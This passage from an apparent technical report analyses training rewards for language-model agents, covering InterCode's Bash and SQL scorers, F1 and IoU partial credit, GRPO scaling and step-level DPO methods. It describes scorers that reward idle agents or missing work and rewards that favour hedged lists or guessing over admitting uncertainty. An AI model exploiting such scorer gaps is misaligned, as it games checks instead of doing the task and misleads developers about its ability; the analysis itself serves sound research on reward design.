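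$$0.34 \times 0 + 0.33 \times 1 + 0.33 \times 1 = 0.66.$$

The table shows the calculation for other outcomes and for a task in which the gold command creates one file and prints nothing. It assumes that two empty outputs have a similarity of 1. The released code presumably does the same, because otherwise a gold command that prints nothing could not earn the full reward in the developers' tests.

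| Task | What the agent does | Output term | Change term | Content term | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report a number | Prints the right number | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Report a number | Prints the right number, leaves a temporary file | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| Report a number | Prints something irrelevant | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Create a file | Creates it correctly | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |
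| Create a file | Does nothing | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| Create a file | Creates it with the wrong contents | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Create a file | Creates it correctly, then lists the folder | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.66 |

When the task is to create a file, an agent that does nothing gets a higher reward than one that creates the file with a mistake in it. It even gets a higher reward than one that creates the file correctly and then lists the folder to check, because the listing replaces the empty output that would have matched the gold command's.

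In GRPO, the 0.66 is harmless on tasks that only ask for information, as long as no rollout changes any files. Every rollout then gets the same 0.66, and subtracting the group mean removes it. The problem is more serious on the file-creation task because the rollouts differ in the change and content terms. In a group with one idle rollout and several near misses, the idle rollout gets the highest reward, so the update makes doing nothing more likely.

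Most of the problem comes from the default value of the content term. If the term were 0 whenever the gold command changes files and the agent makes none of the same changes, the idle agent's reward for the file-creation task would fall from 0.72 to 0.39, well below the 0.67 for a file with the wrong contents. Ignoring the output when the gold command prints nothing would also stop the reward from penalizing the agent that checks its work. The published success rates avoid this problem because they count only a reward of 1, but the average reward could be fairly high for a policy that never completes a task.

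Like InterCode, the agent benchmark WildClawBench has a scorer that gives credit for missing work. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a task in which the agent had to summarize a chapter. The agent read the file and stopped without writing a summary. The benchmark's check marked the submission invalid, but the scoring program gave it full marks.

### Audits of the Bash tasks and scorer

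Westenfelder, Hemberg and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Supported Natural Language to Bash Translation*, checked InterCode's Bash tasks by hand. They counted 224 pairs of instructions and gold commands, compared with 200 in the original paper. Of these, 102 had at least one error and another 11 were duplicates, leaving 111 sound pairs. In 67 pairs, the gold command failed to run or didn't do what the instruction asked. In 57, the instruction was impossible or left out necessary information, and in 32, the container lacked something a valid command needed, such as a file or program. Some pairs had several of these faults.

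A wrong gold command is especially harmful in training because the policy earns the full reward only by reproducing the wrong result. The original tests could not detect most such errors because they compared each gold command's result with itself. Any command that ran without an error passed, even if it answered a different question.

Westenfelder and colleagues also found a bug in the script that resets the containers. InterCode runs the agent's command and the gold command in separate containers, which should start out identical. The bug caused differences between their file systems to build up over time, so the same command could have different effects in the two containers.

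They then tested how well the output comparison alone recognizes correct commands. Their corrected and extended dataset has 300 tasks with two valid commands each, giving 300 pairs of equivalent commands. To get 300 non-equivalent pairs, they shifted one column of the dataset by ten places, so that each command was paired with one for another task. They ran the commands and accepted a pair as equivalent if the TF-IDF similarity of the printed outputs was at least 0.75.

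The method had a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.65, so it almost never accepted a pair that wasn't equivalent, but it rejected about 105 of the 300 equivalent pairs. Many of these rejections come from differences in format. For example, when the instruction is to print the disk usage of the current directory, the gold command *du -s .* prints a plain number, while *du -d 0 -h* prints the size with a unit. Both commands are correct, but their outputs have little text in common. InterCode's success rate requires a similarity of 1, so it would probably reject even more correct commands. When GPT-4 compared the outputs instead, recall rose to 0.91 and precision stayed at 0.99.

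The precision figure is less informative than it looks because the commands in the non-equivalent pairs were written for unrelated tasks, so their outputs were usually easy to tell apart. A policy in training mostly makes smaller mistakes, such as a count off by one or a list in the wrong order, and the test included few if any pairs that differed so slightly.

The tasks are also narrow. *Execution-Based Evaluation of Natural Language to Bash and PowerShell for Incident Remediation* (2024) criticizes an earlier interactive environment, apparently InterCode, for reusing 200 NL2Bash prompts and testing only single-line commands. A high reward on these tasks is weak evidence that an agent can write longer scripts.

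## Building a training reward from an overlap score

Token F1 and IoU score an answer that a program has already extracted from the model's output, but a reward function must score every rollout, including those that give no answer or put it in the wrong place. The developer must decide what reward those rollouts get, whether a well-formed wrong answer gets more than zero, and whether a fully correct answer gets a bonus. Search agents that use the same F1 formula differ on all of these points.

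### Finding the answer and checking the format

Chen and colleagues told the model to put its final answer in a LaTeX box inside a pair of answer tags, and they scored only the contents of the box. The box let the model write a sentence around its answer without lowering its F1. In *DeepResearcher*, Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained an agent on live web searches and instead scored the text between the answer tags.

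A format check can cover more than the answer. Song and colleagues require separate tags for reasoning and answer, only a short answer inside the answer tags, and no garbled text. They also forbid the model from writing retrieved documents itself instead of calling the search engine, because it could invent a passage to support whatever answer it was about to give.

Sun and colleagues left out a format reward because their models consistently produced well-formed responses without one. Jayadas and colleagues made formatting easier by using the tool-call tags their model already used. They also kept the same scoring code and prompt template in training and evaluation, so formatting differences can't cause a gap between the two scores.

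### Published recipes

In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) start from F1 and subtract 0.1 if the rollout contains no search and another 0.1 if it contains no answer. Plain F1 gives a missing answer the same 0 as a wrong one, and they blame this for answer avoidance in their training runs.

José, Cação and colleagues (2024) describe an older method in *Question Answering with Texts and Tables through Deep Reinforcement Learning*. At each step, their agent chooses whether to retrieve texts, retrieve tables or pass everything to a separate reader model, which writes the answer.

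The table applies each recipe to four rollouts that end in an exact answer, an answer with an F1 of 0.5, a well-formed answer with no overlap, and no answer. All four include a search, and only the last fails the format check. The scores leave out José and colleagues' small penalty for each retrieval.

| Recipe | Rule | Exact | Half overlap | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match (Search-R1) | 1 for a match, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
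| Sun and colleagues (ZeroSearch) | F1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Chen and colleagues (ReSearch) | F1; if F1 is 0, then 0.1 for correct format | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Xu and colleagues (Search-R1++) | F1, minus 0.1 for no search, minus 0.1 for no answer | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Zheng and colleagues (DeepResearcher) | F1 if the format is correct, otherwise −1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| Song and colleagues (R1-Searcher, second stage) | F1, minus 2 for bad format | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −2 |
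| José and colleagues | 2 for an exact match, F1 for partial overlap, −0.5 for none; minus 0.02 per retrieval | 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

José and colleagues' agent can't finish without calling the reader, because the reader runs automatically after the third retrieval. The last entry in their row is the reward an empty answer would earn.

No recipe ranks a worse rollout above a better one here. Exact match gives the last three rollouts the same reward, and the recipes of Sun and José tie the last two. The other four recipes rank every rollout in the same order, without ties, and differ only in the size of the gaps between rewards.

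The ranking does change if a correct answer comes with a formatting error. Suppose a rollout gives "Denver Broncos" in the right place but never closes its reasoning tag. Chen and colleagues' formula checks the format only when F1 is 0, so this rollout earns 1. Sun's and Xu's recipes also give it 1, but Zheng's and Song's give it −1, which is less than they give a wrong answer with intact tags.

### The format floor

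Chen and colleagues' recipe gives a *format floor* of 0.1 to a well-formed answer that has no overlap with the gold answer. This reward replaces the F1 of zero and isn't added to higher scores, so an F1 of 0.5 earns 0.5, not 0.6.

The rule as written has a small flaw: an answer with an F1 between 0 and 0.1 earns its F1, which is less than a well-formed answer with no overlap would earn. This happens only when the answer is long. For example, if the gold answer has two words and the given answer contains one of them, F1 falls below 0.1 only if the given answer has at least 19 words. Rewarding a well-formed answer with the larger of its F1 and 0.1 would remove the flaw.

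The floor also rewards guessing without a search. In an early pilot by Jayadas and colleagues with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the floor seemed to hide the signal that should have taught the model to use its search tool, so their main experiment included F1 without a floor.

### How GRPO changes the gaps

Because GRPO measures each reward against the group's mean and spread, adding the same number to every reward changes nothing, and neither does doubling them all. Only the relative sizes of the gaps matter. If the four rollouts above formed one group, they would get these advantages:

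| Recipe | Exact | Half overlap | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match (Search-R1) | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Sun and colleagues | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Chen and colleagues | +1.52 | +0.25 | −0.76 | −1.02 |
| Xu and colleagues | +1.48 | +0.34 | −0.80 | −1.03 |
| Zheng and colleagues | +1.18 | +0.51 | −0.17 | −1.52 |
| Song and colleagues | +0.99 | +0.55 | +0.11 | −1.65 |
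| José and colleagues | +1.59 | +0.12 | −0.86 | −0.86 |

Some of these groups used other algorithms, so the table compares their reward rules without reconstructing their training runs. A floor of 0.1 and a penalty of 0.1 have nearly the same effect. A large penalty also affects wrong answers. With a penalty of 1, the wrong answer's reward is close to the group average, so the update barely discourages it. With a penalty of 2, the missing answer pulls the average below 0, so the wrong answer is above average and the update makes it more likely. This effect disappears once the policy stops making formatting errors.

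The size of the penalty can also be irrelevant. Suppose a group has five rollouts, the number Jayadas and colleagues use, and four give wrong answers while one gives no answer. Chen's recipe rewards each wrong answer with 0.1 and the missing answer with 0. Xu's gives 0 and −0.1, and Zheng's gives 0 and −1. After GRPO's scaling, all three give each wrong answer an advantage of +0.5 and the missing answer −2. F1 alone gives all five rollouts the same reward, so the policy learns nothing from them.

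A floor of 0.1 therefore has its full effect in any group where no answer overlaps with the gold answer, which is common early in training on hard questions. REINFORCE with a plain average as its baseline doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so Zheng's penalty would have ten times the effect of Xu's in the same group. A penalty that works with one algorithm may need a different value with another.

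### Bonuses for correct answers and charges for actions

José and colleagues adapted their reward from R³, a 2017 question-answering system that gave −1 for an answer with no overlap. They reduced the penalty to −0.5 because their questions were hard. The system that inspired their design had an F1 of only 20.9 out of 100 on the test set, so most answers were likely to be penalized. Their own agent had an F1 of 19.03.

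José and colleagues gave an exact match a reward of 2, which makes the last step to a correct answer much more valuable. "Champion Denver Broncos" earns 0.8, and removing the first word raises the reward by 1.2, compared with 0.2 under F1 alone. The bonus also makes gambling more attractive. Suppose the policy must choose between a guaranteed F1 of 0.5 and an answer that is either exactly right or has no overlap. The gamble has the higher expected reward when its chance of success is above 50% under F1 alone, but above only 40% with the bonus.

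The bonus depends on exact match, so it is wrong whenever exact match is wrong. The correct full name "Barack Hussein Obama II" gets a reward of 0.67, a third of what "Barack Obama" gets.

Developers also disagree about whether to penalize searching. José and colleagues subtract 0.02 from the reward for each retrieval, to discourage the agent from collecting unnecessary texts and tables. With at most three retrievals, the total penalty never exceeds 0.06. Xu and colleagues instead penalize the agent for not searching, so a correct answer from memory receives a reward of 0.9.

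Song and colleagues reward searching only in a short first stage, which uses 350 questions of medium difficulty. A rollout earns 0.5 for making at least one search and 0.5 for correct format, regardless of its answer. The second stage, with about 8,100 questions, removes the search reward and introduces F1. This avoids having to balance the search reward against F1 in a single formula, but the policy could stop searching once it is no longer rewarded for it.

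### Crediting individual steps

All these recipes produce a single reward per rollout. If an SQL agent finds the right table and then writes a bad join, a low reward discourages both steps. Averaging over many rollouts eventually distinguishes the good step from the bad one, but this takes a lot of data. An alternative is to estimate the value of each step from what tends to happen after it.

Xiong, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement*, do this with a method called IPR. They tested it on three tasks, including a modified version of InterCode's SQL environment that calculates the IoU of the result when the agent submits. It works as follows:

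1. GPT-4 solves the training tasks, and the researchers keep only the trajectories with a reward of 1. They fine-tune a smaller model, Llama-2-7B, to imitate these expert trajectories.
2. The smaller model starts partway through an expert trajectory and continues from there by itself.
3. To estimate the value of its next step, a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model completes the task five times from that point. The value is the average final reward. The expert's next step gets a value in the same way.
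4. If the model's step is worth less than the expert's by more than 0.1, and its own attempt also ends with a lower reward, the two continuations become a training pair.

Suppose the five completions after the expert's step receive rewards of 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and those after the model's step receive 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. The two steps then have values of 0.6 and 0.3, so the pair qualifies if the model's own attempt ended with a reward below 1.

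The training then uses Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse outputs. For a better continuation $y^+$ and a worse one $y^-$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model and $\beta$ is a constant. Reducing the loss raises the probability of the better continuation relative to the worse one. The IoU doesn't appear in the formula, because its only role is to decide which continuation is better. A difference of 0.2 and a difference of 0.9 produce the same kind of pair.

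Xiong and colleagues add a second DPO loss for whole trajectories and a loss for imitating the better trajectory, then repeat the procedure several times. Partial credit affects only the estimated values of the steps. Every expert trajectory has a reward of 1, so the model's attempt counts as worse whenever its IoU is below 1, just as it would with pass/fail scoring.

Those estimates are noisy. Suppose two equally good steps each lead to complete success half the time and complete failure otherwise. With five completions each, the model's step will still appear worse by more than 0.1 about 38% of the time. Requiring a lower final reward removes some of these false pairs. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, Xiong and colleagues compared their pairs with a hand-written scoring rule for individual pages, and the two agreed on the better action in up to 82% of cases. They didn't report a similar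 check for SQL.

### Results on InterCode-SQL

Xiong and colleagues report these average rewards, multiplied by 100, on 200 SQL test tasks. All methods in the table start from Llama-2-7B.

| Method | What it learns from | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Expert trajectories | 54.9 |
| PPO | Final reward | 52.4 |
| ETO | Pairs of successful and failed trajectories | 57.2 |
| Step-PPO | Estimated step rewards | 60.2 |
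| IPR | Pairs of steps and trajectories | 61.3 |

Xiong and colleagues describe IPR's lead over ETO as 7.2%, a relative figure that corresponds to 4.1 points. IPR's lead over Step-PPO is only 1.1 points, equal to about two of the 200 tasks. IPR's average of 61.3 and the ETO figure both come from each method's best round. IPR's average rose from 56.6 after one round to 61.3 after four, then fell to 57.9 after five.

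Removing the step-level pairs reduced IPR's average to 58.0, and removing the whole-trajectory pairs reduced it to 59.3. Removing the imitation loss reduced it much further, to 31.7. DPO can reduce its loss by making the worse trajectory less likely without making the better one more likely, and in SQL there are many more incorrect queries than correct ones.

IPR samples the same number of completions for every step it compares. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) try to use fewer in *RRO*. Their method, Reward Rising Optimization, estimates the value of the previous step, then samples possible next steps one at a time and values each by the average reward of several completions. It stops at the first candidate whose value is at least that of the previous step. That candidate becomes the preferred half of a DPO pair, and the lowest-valued candidate sampled becomes the rejected half. The model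 generates both, whereas the preferred half of an IPR pair comes from GPT-4.

The argument for this stopping rule is that a step's true value is the average value of the steps that might follow it, weighted by their probabilities, so at least one of those steps must be at least as good as the average. This isn't guaranteed when the values are estimated from a few completions, and an overestimate for the previous step could keep the search going for a long time.

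The published algorithm also doesn't handle the case where the first candidate meets the condition. That candidate is then both the highest-valued and the lowest-valued, so the pair contains the same step twice and provides no training signal. Wang and colleagues report an average of 1.64 samples for SQL. If that number counts candidates per step, at least 36% of the searches must have stopped at the first candidate.

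They used a smaller model, Gemma-2 with 2 billion parameters, and got these results on InterCode-SQL:

| Method | Samples | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0 | 45.33 |
| ETO | 1 | 47.13 |
| IPR | 3 | 52.39 |
| Fixed number of candidates | 5 | 54.68 |
| RRO | 1.64 | 55.08 |

RRO leads a fixed number of candidates by just 0.40 points, so its main advantage is that it needs less sampling. The sample counts appear to leave out the completions needed to value each candidate, which would add to the total for both methods. IPR again got worse with too much training, falling to 42.5 with five samples, below the fine-tuned model it started from.

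Step-level pairs don't always help. *PGPO* (2025), which trains agents to plan in pseudocode, added step rewards in the style of IPR, and performance fell. A manual check of the training data found some pairs with no clear reason to prefer one side. Later methods are meant to make the pairs more reliable. One of these, CSO, searches failed trajectories for critical steps and keeps an alternative only after continued rollouts confirm that it is better, according to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025).

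Neither Xiong et al. nor Wang et al. replaced IoU with execution match while keeping the rest of the method the same. Their results therefore support learning from step-level pairs, but they don't show that partial credit helped.

### Average reward and success rate

The SQL figures above are average rewards, whereas Yang and colleagues reported success rates, which ignore partial credit. The two measures can rank agents differently. An agent that solves half its tasks perfectly and gets 0 on the others has an average reward of 50 and a success rate of 50%. An agent that gets an IoU of 0.6 on every task has a higher average reward, 60, but a success rate of 0%.

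The average reward is never lower than the success rate on the same tasks, because each success contributes a full point and no reward is negative. IPR's average reward of 61.3 therefore means that it solved at most 61.3% of the test tasks, and possibly far fewer.

This bound also helps with an apparent contradiction between the papers. GPT-4's average reward in Xiong and colleagues' tests was 38.5, so its success rate there was at most 38.5%, compared with 73.7% in Yang and colleagues' Try Again setting. The choice of metric can't explain this gap, because it would make Xiong and colleagues' figure the higher one. But the settings differed, since Xiong and colleagues' agents had to decide for themselves when to submit. The tasks also differed, with Xiong and colleagues using 1,700 for training and testing and the original SQL environment using 1,034.

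## What behaviour each reward favours

When the answer is certain, exact match, token F1 and IoU all favour giving it. They differ in what they favour when the answer is uncertain. An ideal policy would then give the response with the highest expected reward, which might be a single guess, a list of candidates or a deliberately incomplete answer. Training can produce a policy that responds differently, because the policy learns only from the answers it samples and GRPO rescales their rewards.

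### How F1 and IoU are related

For the same pair of collections, each score determines the other. Let the collections have $m$ and $n$ items and share $s$. Since $F_1 = 2s/(m+n)$, the total $m+n$ equals $2s/F_1$ whenever $s$ is above 0. Substituting this into the formula for IoU gives

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{s}{m+n-s} = \frac{s}{2s/F_1 - s} = \frac{F_1}{2-F_1}.$$

If $s$ is 0, both scores are 0 and the formula still holds. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to scoring methods in image analysis, gives the same formula but calls F1 the "Dice similarity coefficient". The formula holds only if both scores treat repeated items the same way.

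| F1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 1 |

IoU is lower than F1 except when both are 0 or 1, because it penalizes errors more heavily. Both scores have the form $s/(s + w e)$, where $s$ is the number of shared items and $e$ is the number of surplus and missing items. According to *Optimization for Medical Image Segmentation* (2020), the weight $w$ is 1/2 for F1 and 1 for IoU.

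A higher F1 always means a higher IoU, so the two scores rank any two answers to the same question in the same order. But averages of the two scores can give different rankings, as *From Formulas to Protocols* (2026) points out for averages over images. Suppose one policy is exactly right on half its questions and has no overlap on the rest, while another gets an F1 of 0.6 on every question. The first policy averages 0.5 on both scores, while the second averages 0.6 on F1 and 0.43 on IoU. Training maximises an average, so the choice between F1 and IoU can change which policy it favours.

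Maximising expected F1 instead of expected IoU can lower expected IoU by only a limited amount. Let $f$ be the highest expected F1 that any policy could achieve. No policy can have an expected IoU above $f$, because IoU never exceeds F1. The policy that maximises expected F1 has an expected IoU of at least $f/(2-f)$, by Jensen's inequality, because IoU is a convex function of F1. Its shortfall in expected IoU is therefore at most $f - f/(2-f)$, which is never more than about 0.17. This assumes that the gold answer is never empty. Waegeman, Dembczyński and colleagues (2013), in *On the Bayes-optimality of F-measure Maximizers*, proved a looser limit of $1 - f/2$, under a convention that scores two empty collections as 1 for F1 and 0 for IoU.

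### Paris or Lyon

Suppose a policy has read conflicting pages about where a company was founded. It gives Paris a probability of 60% and Lyon 40%, and these probabilities are accurate, so that in many situations like this one the likelier candidate is right 60% of the time. These are the expected rewards:

| Answer | Exact match | F1 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Lyon | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
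| Paris Lyon | 0 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| Paris or Lyon | 0 | 0.5 | 0.33 |

Suppose the correct answer is either "Paris" or "Lyon", and the probability that it is "Paris" is between 1/2 and 2/3. Answering "Paris" earns an expected reward equal to that probability under exact match, IoU and F1. Answering "Paris Lyon" always scores 0 under exact match, 1/2 under IoU and 2/3 under F1, because one of its two words matches the one-word gold answer. The best answer is therefore "Paris" under exact match and IoU, and "Paris Lyon" under F1.

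Including the word "or" makes the hedge score lower than a plain guess, so F1 favours a bare list. A comma between the cities doesn't lower the score, but under the SQuAD rules a slash without spaces would produce the single word "parislyon", which matches neither city.

Let $p$ be the probability of the more likely city. Answering with that city alone earns $p$ on average under all three rewards. Under F1, the hedge earns 2/3, so it is better when $p$ is below 2/3. Under IoU, the hedge earns 1/2, so it is never better, because the more likely of two candidates has a probability of at least 1/2. The two answers tie under IoU when $p$ is exactly 1/2.

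The same arithmetic applies when an SQL agent is unsure which of two queries answers a question and submits a query that combines both results. If the results have the same number of rows and no rows in common, the combined result also earns 2/3 under F1 and 1/2 under IoU, apart from any adjustment for order.

### Longer lists

The 2/3 rule doesn't apply directly when there are more than two candidates. Suppose Paris has a probability of 60%, and Lyon and Nice have 20% each. "Paris Lyon" earns an F1 of 2/3 only if Paris or Lyon is right, so its expected F1 is 0.8 × 2/3 ≈ 0.53. "Paris" alone is the better answer, with an expected F1 of 0.6.

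Let $S_k$ be the combined probability of the $k$ most likely candidates, each one word. A list of all $k$ has an expected F1 of $2S_k/(k+1)$ and an expected IoU of $S_k/k$. The expected IoU is the average probability of the listed candidates, which can't exceed the highest probability among them, so no list has a higher expected IoU than the single most likely candidate. Mortier, Wydmuch and colleagues (2019) proved this in *Efficient Set-Valued Prediction in Multi-Class Classification* for what they call precision, which equals IoU when exactly one candidate is correct.

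For F1, Waegeman and colleagues give a rule, originally due to del Coz and colleagues, for when to stop adding candidates: stop at the first $k$ for which

$$S_k \ge (k+1)\,p_{k+1},$$

where $p_{k+1}$ is the probability of the next candidate. For a list of one, this means adding the runner-up only if it is more than half as likely as the favourite. Lyon qualifies at 40% against 60%, but not at 20% against 60%.

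*Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) gives a related rule for classifiers that label many items, any number of which may be positive. If the classifier's probabilities are accurate, it maximises F1 by marking an item as positive whenever its probability is at least half the best achievable F1. Rearranging the stopping rule gives a similar condition for single answers. A candidate belongs on the list if its probability is more than half the expected F1 of the list without it. In the first example, "Paris" has an expected F1 of 0.6, so Lyon belongs on the list because its probability of 0.4 is more than 0.3.

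The condition gets easier to meet as the policy becomes less certain, so F1 favours longer lists. Lipton and colleagues showed that a classifier with no useful information gets its best expected F1 by marking everything as positive. The same holds for questions with a single correct answer. If ten cities are equally likely, naming one earns an expected F1 of 0.1, while naming all ten earns 2/11, or 0.18.

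Under precision, a single candidate is always among the best answers. Whether this is a fault depends on who reads the answer. Mortier and colleagues call precision "pointless" for their purpose because they want systems to list several candidates when unsure, for example so that a doctor can investigate a short list of possible diseases. Someone training a search agent to give one short answer would want this property.

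### Incomplete and approximate answers

Partial credit can also favour leaving out an uncertain detail. Suppose a policy is certain that a composer was born in June 1943, but its best guess for the day, the 2nd, has only a 30% chance of being right. "June 1943" shares two words with the three-word gold answer, so it earns an F1 of 4/5 whatever the day is. "2 June 1943" earns 1 if the day is right and 2/3 if it is wrong, for an expected F1 of 0.77. F1 therefore favours omitting the day when the guess has less than a 40% chance of being right, and IoU favours omitting it below 33%. Exact match always favours including the day, since "June 1943" earns nothing.

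The incomplete answer is arguably better here, because everything in it is true. All-or-nothing scores can favour much worse choices when the gold answer is a collection of rows. Suppose an SQL agent assigns an 80% probability to the correct result being nine of ten known products, with each equally likely to be the one left out. It assigns the other 20% to a different reading of the question, under which the correct result is a single unrelated row. Execution match favours returning the unrelated row, which has a 20% chance of being right, compared with 8% for any particular set of nine products. Returning all ten products has an expected IoU of 0.72 and an expected F1 of 0.76, but always scores zero under execution match.

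Waegeman and colleagues calculated that a policy which always chooses the most likely collection can fall short of the best possible expected F1 by up to 0.49 with three possible items and 0.87 with ten. These worst cases require probabilities as awkward as those in the example. When one complete result is much more likely than all the others, the rewards favour the same choice.

### Guessing and "I don't know"

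Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that language models guess partly because most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this scoring, a guess can gain a point but can't lose one. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

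The argument applies to any reward that is never negative. The expected reward of an answer $y$ is

$$\sum_g P(g)\,R(y, g),$$

where $P(g)$ is the probability that the gold answer is $g$. No term in the sum is below 0, so a guess never earns less on average than "I don't know", which normally shares no words with the gold answer and earns 0. The guess earns strictly more if it has any chance of scoring at all.

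F1 gives a guess partial credit for a single shared word, whereas exact match requires the whole answer to be right. A policy with no information about a person's birthday that answers "3 July" has a 1 in 365 chance of an exact match, or about 0.003. F1 also gives 0.5 if the birthday is on one of the other 30 days in July or on the 3rd of one of the other 11 months, so the expected F1 is (1 + 15 + 5.5)/365, or about 0.06. This is more than 20 times the expected exact match. The numerical format that Kalai and colleagues requested would remove this advantage, because "03-07" normalises to one word and so scores either 0 or 1.

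None of the seven recipes compared earlier gives "I don't know" a higher reward than a wrong answer. To encourage "I don't know" answers, a developer has to make the program detect them and score them differently. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0, then guessing has a higher expected reward than "I don't know" only when the chance of being right is above 50%. With a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, that threshold rises to 75%.

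Another option is to give a small reward for "I don't know". *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining can substantially reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. Combining such a reward with F1 is harder than combining it with exact match, because the reward for abstaining must exceed the expected F1 of a guess rather than the chance that the guess is right. Suppose "I don't know" earns 0.3 and the answer is equally likely to be any of four people called Obama. Naming one of them by first name and surname has an expected F1 of 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5, or about 0.63. Guessing therefore earns more than abstaining on average, even though the guess will be wrong three times out of four.

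### What a group of five rollouts teaches

The discussion so far has assumed that the policy picks the answer with the highest expected reward. In training, it learns from a few sampled rollouts at a time. Suppose GRPO samples five answers to a question whose gold answer is "Barack Obama". Four share no words with the gold answer, and the fifth is "Michelle Obama", with an F1 of 0.5. The group's mean reward is 0.1 and its standard deviation is 0.2, so "Michelle Obama" gets an advantage of (0.5 − 0.1)/0.2 = +2 even though it is wrong. The other four get −0.5 each.

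Now replace the fifth answer with 38 words of rambling that happen to include "Obama". Its F1 is 2/(38 + 2), or 0.05. The mean falls to 0.01 and the standard deviation to 0.02, so the advantage is again +2. For any reward $r$ above 0, the mean is $r/5$ and the standard deviation is $2r/5$, which gives

$$\frac{r - r/5}{2r/5} = 2.$$

The size of the reward cancels out, so a completely correct answer in this group would also get +2, and the update would reinforce it no more strongly than the rambling one.

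These numbers depend on some details of the reward and the algorithm. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, if the other four answers are well formed, the format floor lifts them above the rambling one, whose advantage becomes −2. Wan and colleagues divide by one less than the group size when computing the standard deviation, which changes the +2 to +1.79. RLOO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the size of the partial credit still affects the advantage, which is 0.5 for "Michelle Obama" and 0.05 for the rambling answer.

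Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested the effect of this cancellation on agents in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. The agents got a small extra reward, with a weight varied from 0.01 to 0.1, for improving their predictions of what they would see next. In groups where every rollout failed, the rollouts differed mainly in this extra reward, and the largest advantages were about as big at the lowest weight as at the highest. All three runs collapsed to a success rate of 0 or 1%. Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored performance to the level of agents without the extra reward.

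The collapse is a reason for caution about small rewards in general, but it doesn't show that F1 has the same effect. An agent could predict its surroundings almost perfectly without attempting the task, while overlap with the gold answer is usually related to correctness. The cancellation also holds only while the small reward accounts for most of the spread in rewards. If one of the five rollouts is correct and earns 1, a reward of 0.05 for another makes little difference.

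Exact match can't produce such extreme rescaling. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) shows that in groups of eight with rewards of only 0 and 1, the largest non-zero standard deviation is 1.51 times the smallest. Fractional rewards have no such limit, although the paper presents its example of extreme amplification as a worst case. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division by the standard deviation helped when rewards were dense and noisy but mattered little when they were sparse and noise-free. F1 is closer to the dense and noisy kind, since small differences in overlap are often unrelated to correctness. Wan and colleagues saw no clear gain from a version of GRPO without the division, but those runs apparently used a model judge's verdicts as the reward.

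### How often a group teaches nothing

Under exact match, the group with "Michelle Obama" has five rewards of 0, so it teaches nothing. Early in Jayadas and colleagues' training runs, between 4.5% and 4.8% of rollouts were exact matches. At a success rate of 4.5%, the chance that all five rollouts fail is

$$(1 - 0.045)^5 \approx 0.79.$$

The policy would therefore learn nothing from about four in five groups. The true share was probably higher, because the calculation assumes that every question is equally hard. If the policy instead never succeeds on 90% of questions and succeeds 45% of the time on the rest, the average is still 4.5%, but about 91% of groups fail completely.

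Larger groups reduce the share of groups that fail completely. With eight rollouts, the number Wan and colleagues use, the share falls from 79% to 69%, and it takes 16 rollouts to get below half. A better policy helps more. At a success rate of 20%, only a third of groups of five fail completely.

Partial credit gives some reward to groups in which every rollout would earn 0 under exact match, though perhaps to fewer groups than expected. In Jayadas and colleagues' early rollouts, the average reward was 0.072 with F1 and 0.045 with exact match, so partial matches added 0.027 per rollout. If a typical partial match is worth 0.5, about 5% of rollouts had one, and nearly 10% earned some reward once exact matches are included. All five rollouts would then still earn 0 in about 60% of groups. This is a rough estimate, because Jayadas and colleagues didn't record how rewards varied within groups.

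### When training favours a different answer

Dividing by the standard deviation can also change which answer training favours. Suppose the policy that gives Paris 60% and Lyon 40% produces only the answers "Paris" and "Paris Lyon" in its rollouts. The hedge, "Paris Lyon", has an F1 of 0.67 whichever city is right, while "Paris" scores 1 if Paris is right and 0 if Lyon is. The hedge has the higher expected F1 because it scores only 0.33 less than "Paris" in the first case and 0.67 more in the second. GRPO removes this difference in size, so for a given mix of the two answers, the advantages are equally large in both cases. Since "Paris" scores higher in 60% of cases, the average update makes it more likely. The probability of Paris above which training favours "Paris" over the hedge therefore falls from 2/3 to 1/2.

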